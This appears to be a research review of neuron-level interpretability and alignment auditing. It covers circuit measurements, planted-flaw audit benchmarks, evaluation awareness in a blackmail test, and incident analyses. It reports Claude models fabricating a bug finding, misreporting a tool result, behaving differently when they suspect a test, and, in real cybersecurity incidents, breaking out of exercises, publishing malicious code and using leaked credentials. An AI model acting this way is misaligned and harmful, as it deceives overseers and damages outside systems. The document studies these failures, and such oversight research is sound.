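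The researchers graded each circuit using m, the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. To take a unit out of action, they replaced its activation with its average over a dataset. The two grades are

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

Here m_model is the value of m in the intact model, m_circuit is its value when only the circuit works, m_rest is its value when only the circuit is disabled, and m_none is its value when all units are disabled. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 in the intact model and 0 with every unit disabled. If m is 3.8 when only a circuit of 200 neurons works, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. If m is 0.2 when only those neurons are disabled, its completeness is 0.05.

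Sparsity is measured by the number of units a circuit needs to score well. Arora and colleagues ranked the units by their estimated effect on m, added them to the circuit starting with the largest effect, and tested the circuit on new sentences. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, so neurons were about as sparse as SAE features.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the MLP's output, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller. The rest of the gap came from how researchers estimated each unit's effect. The usual method averages over several steps between two prompts and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which holds the model's nonlinear operations fixed and needs only one calculation:

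estimated effect = Δv × ∂m/∂v

where Δv is the difference in the unit's activation between the two sentences, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and ∂m/∂v is the change in m per unit of activation.

This is good evidence that the older comparisons were biased against neurons. It doesn't show that 200 neurons can handle grammar on their own, because the attention layers stayed active throughout and choosing between two verb forms is an easy task.

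Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of Llama. They traced the answer "Austin" to 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups like those Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude, including one for Texas and one that promotes "Austin". Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in ways that matched the group's supposed role. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

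The interventions are more convincing than the labels. The researchers chose 23 neurons out of 257 partly because their descriptions made sense, yet some of those descriptions fit their groups only loosely. According to the descriptions, one neuron in the "Austin" group responds to words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who helped study the network at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks he and others misread the neuron. He now argues that it detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting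 by MIT Technology Review.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata withdrew another standard example. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car detector in InceptionV1 that seemed to pass its signal to a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this for superposition, in which the dog neurons stored the car information for later neurons to recover. But Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

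Cammarata also retrained the network with newer design changes that help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the retrained version were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small networks had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If superposition were the main way of saving space, the small networks should have combined unrelated things, but he found that they combined related ones.

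This is the essay's strongest evidence, but it comes from networks that only classify images. A language model has to store far more miscellaneous facts, so it may be more likely to use the same neuron for unrelated things.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from its existing ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its uses were unrelated.

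For language models, Cammarata's estimates concern neuron poles. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the incoming vector, and g and u are the neuron's two lists of weights. The product can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

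In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models may explain much of the difference, but the two figures measure different things. The newer one counts a neuron with one role at each pole as two successes, even though that neuron has two roles.

### What counts as one job

The 90% figure depends on how much weak activity a researcher counts. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. Another responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. A strict researcher could say that each neuron represents several concepts.

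Tools can also make a neuron appear to respond to a second, unrelated thing when it doesn't. Some passages that seemed unrelated to the Titanic had "boat" as the next word, which the tool missed because it used only earlier words. In small samples, when Cammarata considered only strong activity, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He advises against relying on any single score and says he kept a rough number because early readers felt lost without one.

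These caveats make the claim hard to test. The idea of recursive generalization makes it harder still, because a determined reader can find a chain of small steps between almost any two things. The best evidence for such a chain is a training record showing that the neuron's later use grew out of its earlier one. Cammarata says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, but researchers who don't share his hypothesis need to check it on neurons picked at random.

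Even if the history is correct, the activity of a neuron that detects a V shape isn't enough to tell whether a picture contains a cat or a car.

Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

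### Predicting a neuron from its description

Cammarata's colleagues followed with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, separately for each token, the model's prediction error (its loss) rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range. Weak activations, where neurons look most confusing, would then matter much less.

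A 2.9% rise in loss can be substantial. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that researchers should convert such rises into training compute. By that measure, inserting a single leading SAE typically reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth of the compute. If doubling the compute lowered a model's loss by 3%, a 2.9% rise would cancel nearly all of that gain. Nanda has pointed out that the right conversion for a given model is usually hard to find, so this is only a rough guide.

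Tigges and colleagues then studied what neurons do when they are strongly active. For each neuron, they traced which parts of the model drive it and which use its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

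Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

1. A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
2. A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activity, token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the ablated neuron undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
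3. A model used the description to write new text. Some of this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is the weakest because a judge needs only a vague description to tell a passage about Colorado from random text, but a more exact one to tell it from a passage about Utah. Heap and colleagues also found that labels could score well on networks with random weights.

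In everyday use, the judge would also be right about far fewer than 95% of the passages it flags as making a neuron fire. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not it fires. In a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

The second test is much better because it measures whether the description preserves what the neuron does in the model. But it covers only strong activity, and the 73% is a share of only the restorable damage.

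The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents Goodfire had used, and listed kinds of text on which its methods should be tried, including gibberish, jailbreaks, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. This is a fair request, since people want explanations most when a model does something unexpected. The post also suggests judging an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

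### What a neuron adds

A neuron that responds to unrelated things may still have a single effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron is active both on a question about a password-cracking program and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John". An automatically generated description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name.

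An active neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to find the words that each vector promotes. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that a vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

This usefully corrects labels based only on what activates a neuron. However, the 1% figure is partly due to the J-lens being limited to single words. "John" is one word but refers here to two different people. If later layers depend on which John is meant, they must get that information from elsewhere.

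Shone and Dunlap also studied how neurons store facts. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on their work, removing a fact took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. Most of these neurons stood for concepts related to the fact. When the researchers disrupted the neurons that helped the model recall that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another Latin American writer. This would be expected if other neurons still carried part of the description. So a fact can depend on many neurons and still be readable, though reading it takes more work than inspecting a single neuron.

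### Detectors, steering and audits

Neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no dictionary or labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are good enough for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple search chose neurons based on the passages that activate them, their descriptions and the words they promote.

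The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features also did worse than such classifiers in Google DeepMind's test. Adding a neuron's output vector steered the model about as well as trained methods did. In AxBench, SAE features were much worse at steering than the best trained methods, but the two studies used different tests, so this doesn't establish that neurons are better for steering than SAE features.

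The most practical result is an audit of 68 small add-ons that change a model's behaviour. Of these, 58 had a hidden behaviour, such as a false belief or a secret word that the model would hint at but never say. Claude Opus 5.5 investigated without knowing what each add-on had been trained to do. 新智元 gives the results for the 58, each audited three times with each set of tools:

| What the auditor could use | Correct |
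|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that training had changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, and neuron readings | 75% |

The neuron readings therefore account only for the rise from 61% to 75%, not the whole rise from 40%. One model had been trained to bring up Israeli food only in the year 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. Shone and Dunlap think such training mostly reuses neurons whose roles were already fixed, which would explain why the existing neuron descriptions still helped. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, although it could compare them with the training descriptions.

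Neurons also helped explain a failure of unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap gave multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks to 23 models that had undergone this training. Some scored close to chance when they had to pick a letter. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right one first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before.

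That comparison uses only outputs, so it revealed that the knowledge was still there without any analysis of neurons. Analysing neurons helped to show how the training had hidden it. With some training methods, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers, and then neurons that are active on all text suppressed it near the final layer. These neurons had become 3 to 50 times stronger than before the training. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons made some of the right answers the model's top choice again.

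### Where superposition could remain

Neurons could be readable even if superposition exists elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. The residual stream needs compression more, because its few thousand numbers have to carry information between all the layers, while the MLPs together have hundreds of thousands of neurons. Superposition everywhere would also cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors adds that a method for splitting MLPs into their working parts found fewer parts than there are neurons, whereas one would expect more if the neurons held extra computations.

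This position fits the evidence better than a complete rejection of superposition. Turner and colleagues found interference weights in a language model. Overlapping directions in the residual stream give a reason to expect such weights, but Cammarata's account of InceptionV1 does not.

One argument for superposition among neurons is that language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest another explanation, that each fact may use a combination of many neurons, so a neuron for Latin American writers could contribute to hundreds of facts. Some researchers might still call this superposition. For someone trying to interpret a neuron, it matters whether the things that share it are related, because only then does knowing one use help them guess the others.

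Another challenge applies to both SAE features and neurons. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer the model towards one task, but towards an unrelated task when added together. A neuron also adds a fixed vector at varying strengths, so its effect at one strength may be a poor guide to its effect at another. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, the results show that a model can respond like this, but not that its own neurons often make it do so.

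### From readable neurons to a readable model

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, asking how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. These are the results for the families without experts:

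| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The study also found that Goodfire's figure left out a shared expert, which runs on every token. When that expert's neurons are included, Goodfire's procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted similar tokens together. The group has not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire used.

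These counts are consistent with the circuits of about 200 neurons because the two studies asked different questions. Arora and colleagues asked which neurons make a model choose "are" over "is", while inneratom-ai asked which neurons a model needs in order to keep nearly all of its predictive ability. A short explanation is possible for a narrow question about one answer, but not yet for everything a model computes on a single token. Even for the choice of verb, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to reach a faithfulness of 80%, and they say a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

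Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to explain neural networks mathematically, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Nobody has an agreed way to measure that share, but much remains unexplained. Even accurate labels for individual neurons wouldn't explain how they work together to produce an answer.

Goodfire's answer is to have AI agents read the neurons, since agents can run experiments on far more of them than people can. That could solve the problem of having too many neurons for people to read, provided the descriptions remain accurate when agents combine them. The 73% result concerns only one neuron at a time. Small errors could build up from layer to layer, as they do with transcoders, so a harder test would replace thousands of neurons with simulations at once and measure how well the model still predicts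 text.

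## Audits of models with planted and real problems

A safety team may be able to find what is wrong with a model without understanding all of its internals, and audits test whether it can. When colleagues have planted a flaw, the organisers can count how often investigators find it with and without access to the model's internals. The flaws in real models aren't known in advance, so the evidence from auditing them is more indirect.

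### A model that exploits its graders

Companies usually train an assistant using a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate a response. An assistant can learn to exploit errors in these predictions. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do this and challenged four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reused the model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and described how it was trained. In the first stage, the training text included invented documents about an academic paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models were said to share. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these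 preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

Anyone who asks the model for a few recipes can notice the chocolate, but it is hard to find the objective that connects it with dozens of other odd behaviours.

Marks and colleagues tested whether teams could find the planted problem with and without access to the model's internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Features deserve only part of the credit. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools that succeeded in earlier audits of this kind did so by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. The Oxford documents in that data more or less spell out the answer.

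People can't play the game again once they know the answer, so in July 2025 Anthropic had AI agents play it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis, and pooling many agents' findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agent, so these rates may overstate the agent's ability. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning.

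These two tools overlapped more than it seems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. The SAE may therefore have worked largely as an indirect way of searching the data, which a developer who has the data can search directly.

### The same game without the training data

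Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this help. They trained an SAE and an NLA (the pair of models that describes activations in sentences) only on generic text. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. With the NLA and no training data, the agent found the root cause 12–15% of the time. Without the NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

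When the auditor succeeded, it had typically asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and run the NLA over the response. Some of the NLA's descriptions identified the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases" or something similar, most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. The auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts, but this was a clear improvement because it almost never solved the task by other means.

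The describer starts as a copy of the planted model, so its weights also contain information from the Oxford documents. Its descriptions may come from those weights instead of the activation. This makes little difference to an auditor, because the knowledge is in the model either way, but it seriously weakens the evidence that the model was thinking about reward models while it wrote the recipe.

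The researchers also had information that the auditor of an unknown model would lack. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The grading may also have helped a little. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the agents' reports, and the researchers added an instruction to credit evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the older instructions undervalued. The change seems fair, but it favours the NLA over data search.

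When the agent could search the text from the first stage of training, search alone did well and the NLA added nothing. The agent often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse, because they wrongly assumed that the flaw came from that data and searched there. The NLA did help these agents.

The SAE didn't help, with or without data. For example, it had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, the idea that tied the habits together. The NLA helped only narrowly and didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

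### Two models under the J-lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the same model with the planted objective. The J-lens lists single words that an activation makes the model more likely to say. At the start of the model's responses, "reward" and "bias" were regularly among the top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared in a version of the model without the planted objective, and the older logit lens found neither in the version with it.

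Their second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which had led to other kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, forced its reply to begin with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the J-lens word list at that token. When the request was for a function that checks whether a credit card number is valid, a normal model's list contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the cheating model's list included many words like "fraud" and "deliberately". The J-lens showed no such signal on requests unrelated to code.

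The comparison with normal models suggests that these results are not just noise. But the researchers knew which words to count. In the first model, "reward" and "bias" appeared among more common entries such as "chat" and "bot", and an auditor who didn't know what the problem was might have overlooked them.

The cheating model was first trained on documents that described ways to cheat, and it practised cheating only later. The deception words were already common after the documents alone. The J-lens may therefore partly reflect the content of a model's training documents, and a model that was trained on such documents but never cheated might look much the same. Later safety training weakened the signal, yet the model kept misbehaving on longer coding tasks. A suspicious list of words is a reason to investigate further, but the strength of the signal is a poor guide to how badly the model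 will behave.

### Fifty-six planted flaws

An auditing method can do well or badly on one model with a planted flaw for reasons peculiar to that model, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 flaws, including constant flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each flaw in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

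The auditors were agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each audit ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any was right, which is a generous rule. Every auditor could chat with the model being audited, and most had one other tool.

| Extra tool | Audits that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A batch of texts for the model to continue, without chat formatting | 58.0% |
| A batch of prompts that make the model write the user's message | 53.2% |
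| A batch of replies whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the audited model's outputs. In each, a second language model writes many varied prompts, and the auditor reads the responses. When the auditor had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with plain chat.

Like SAEs, these tools owe part of their success to the training data. Text completion found the flaw in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents, presumably because such models tend to reproduce their training documents when they continue raw text. It helped much less with models trained on conversations.

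The tools that use internals were two kinds of steering, SAE features, the logit lens and activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training against confession, they lowered the rate by three or four percentage points. SAE features and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

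A tool's average result can hide the models on which it helped. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The auditor found this in one of 16 audits with plain chat, in eight with SAE features, which pointed it towards AI governance, and in 15 when it supplied the opening words of the model's replies. Another model gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise, and no internal tool helped the auditor find this. When the auditor made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor found the flaw in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the flaw had been planted.

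The auditor sometimes failed to use the internal evidence it had. In the model that faked programming solutions, SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles. A better auditor might have done more with the same features. Readings of internals raised the success rate in Shone and Dunlap's neuron-based audit, which used a much stronger auditor, Claude Opus 5.5. *AuditBench* also didn't test NLAs or the J-lens. Its results are evidence against SAE features and the logit lens as aids for an auditor of modest ability, but much weaker evidence against internal analysis in general.

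All of these planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a flaw that emerged gradually might be more diffuse. In their own tests, success depended heavily on how the flaw was planted, and nobody knows which method produces flaws most like natural ones. Average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

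Since every model in *AuditBench* has a flaw, the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a sound model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included sound models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a test of Anthropic's audit procedure. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. The sabotage models had not been trained to conceal their behaviour, so this result is roughly the minimum an audit should achieve.

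### Suppressing the signs of a test

When Anthropic audits a model that it plans to release, it can't count correct answers. It can watch how the model behaves in staged situations, but good behaviour there is less reassuring if the model can tell that they are staged. One such situation tests whether an AI assistant will resort to blackmail. The assistant has access to a company's email and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair.

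Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised such tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for concepts like "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during the model's training and were active on the emails in the blackmail test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned the test much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. *Balancing rigor and utility* puts the rise in misbehaviour at 0% to 8%.

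Gurnee and colleagues did a similar experiment with the J-lens. They ablated the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the blackmail test 30 times each. The share of runs in which Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs with ablation and none of the 180 without.

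The transcripts already suggested that the good behaviour depended on recognising the test, since the model often began its reasoning by calling the situation a test of its ethics. The text alone couldn't show whether this recognition affected the behaviour. The ablation is fairly strong evidence that it did, although the two rates don't rule out that removing 28 directions made the model reason worse in general. The model still refused in most of the altered runs, now on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

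The 7% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail someone in real life. The situation was still contrived, and the researchers had put the model in a state that ordinary prompts may never produce.

Suppression had smaller effects on a later model. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding of modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic suggested that its tests may make the model look safer than it is, or that checking whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also do this with real users. Suppression can't show which explanation is right. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internals can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

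### Suspicions that a model doesn't write down

Sonnet 4.5 usually wrote down its suspicion that it was being tested. Suspicion that a model doesn't mention is harder to detect, and reading the model's internals seems well suited to finding it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for such cases in Claude Opus 4.6. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, had the NLA describe the activation at each, and asked another model whether the description referred to a test. They marked the whole transcript if at least one answer was positive.

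By this measure, Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, where it never mentioned the suspicion. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. It was above 5% in ten of 16 tests, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

No one can look up what the model believed, so the researchers checked the measure indirectly, with three changes that ought to affect the belief:

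1. They compared tests with real use. The rates were higher on most tests, as expected. Two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming were also marked, but both were conversations about designing tests.
2. They steered the model towards or away from the idea that it was in a test. The measure rose and fell accordingly on all six tests they tried.
3. They had Claude make the prompts more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. On 11 tests, the measure fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

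The checks show that the measure responds to something relevant, but they do less to rule out that the describer, rather than the model, infers that there is a test. A describer that recognised exam questions from their topic and format would also mention tests less often after the rewrite in the third check. Steering avoids this problem, but it shows only that the NLA can detect the idea of a test when researchers have put it there.

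Some descriptions named SWE-bench, but a model could recognise where a problem comes from without concluding anything about who is watching.

The percentages themselves mean little. If a share q of descriptions mention a test, and they do so independently of one another, the share of transcripts marked is

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

A q of only 0.6% gives 26%. The same procedure can also miss a suspicion. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than it was stated in the model's responses, probably because the statement was a short passage in a long response and the 50 tokens usually fell outside it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

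They also accept that simpler methods might work, such as a linear probe or asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. They prefer the NLA to asking the model because a question may lead it to draw new conclusions, and because a deceptive model could lie. These reasons are sensible, but only a direct comparison could show that the NLA is more accurate.

### Two faults in Claude Opus 4.6

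Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user who wrote in English and mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA over the prompt and found that its descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. When they changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the language of the coming reply and rarely named any other foreign language.

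The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the user not being a native English speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them.

This is a good use of an NLA because the descriptions led to a specific guess that the researchers could check without the NLA. The examples plausibly explain the fault, though retraining without them would be a stricter test. The NLA may not have been necessary, because someone who had seen only the replies might also have thought to search for training examples in which the prompt and the reply are in different languages.

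In the second case, a user gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

The transcript alone shows that the report was false, but internal analysis helped explain why. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for 92 from the tool's output.

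It is harder to tell whether the model meant to deceive. The NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think that it registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to mislead anyone. In a similar case, the J-lens showed "hiding" at the tool call, before the wrong result had come back, and "secret" just after. These words could suggest an intention to deceive, but Gurnee and colleagues trace "hiding" to the instructions, which described tool calls as private.

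In other cases from the same audit, a reader could detect the misconduct from the transcript alone. In one, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" as the model changed course, and "fake" before any similar word appeared in its text. These readings give a better idea of when the plan formed.

Anthropic chose all of these cases, and it doesn't report how often NLA descriptions led its researchers to look for problems that didn't exist. The cases therefore show that the method sometimes works on real faults, but not how often it works.

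### The cybersecurity incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a package of malicious code on PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

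Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own words, and concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

Most of the evidence for the new conclusion came from experiments on text. Anthropic took the results Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the systems were real for only 1% of its actions.

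The researchers also reran the model from chosen points in the transcript after editing what it had just read. Adding signs of a real network when the model was about to settle on the malicious package raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. Only a direct statement that the host was live on the public internet kept it from taking the planned route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs. A reminder of the rules stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the transcript, but 40% of the time when the model had taken three turns since.

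These experiments, which need no access to activations, are a more elaborate form of changing the question to see whether the answer changes. They show directly what the model's behaviour did and did not depend on.

Anthropic then checked whether the model's internal activations matched what it wrote. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. It found activations linked to words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called it simulated.

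Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive, which seems right. One description stated that a real payment page had loaded, but the page was real, so the description may reflect what was on the screen rather than a suppressed belief. It would help to know how often NLA descriptions use the word "real" in simulated exercises.

The researchers also interrupted the model to ask whether it was doing harm, and applied NLAs to its answers. In 103 of 2,430 answers that denied any harm, the descriptions consistently referred to rationalising, for example "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the answers were arguments for continuing, so such descriptions might only summarise the text.

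In another incident, an unreleased research model attacked systems that it took to be other competitors' targets. When asked later whether it would go ahead if a target were real, it answered no in 225 of 300 responses, but carried on with the task in 210 of those. NLA descriptions showed stable signs of rationalising in ten of the 210. Anthropic found no reliable signs in responses where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This contrast is weak evidence because the model carried on in all but 15 of the 225 responses. At a rate of ten in 210, a group of 15 would contain no such case about half the time.

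Claude Opus 4.7's text was enough to explain its behaviour. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Researchers reran it with a business record that made the company look more real, but this made no difference. A banner forbidding access cut the share of runs in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero.

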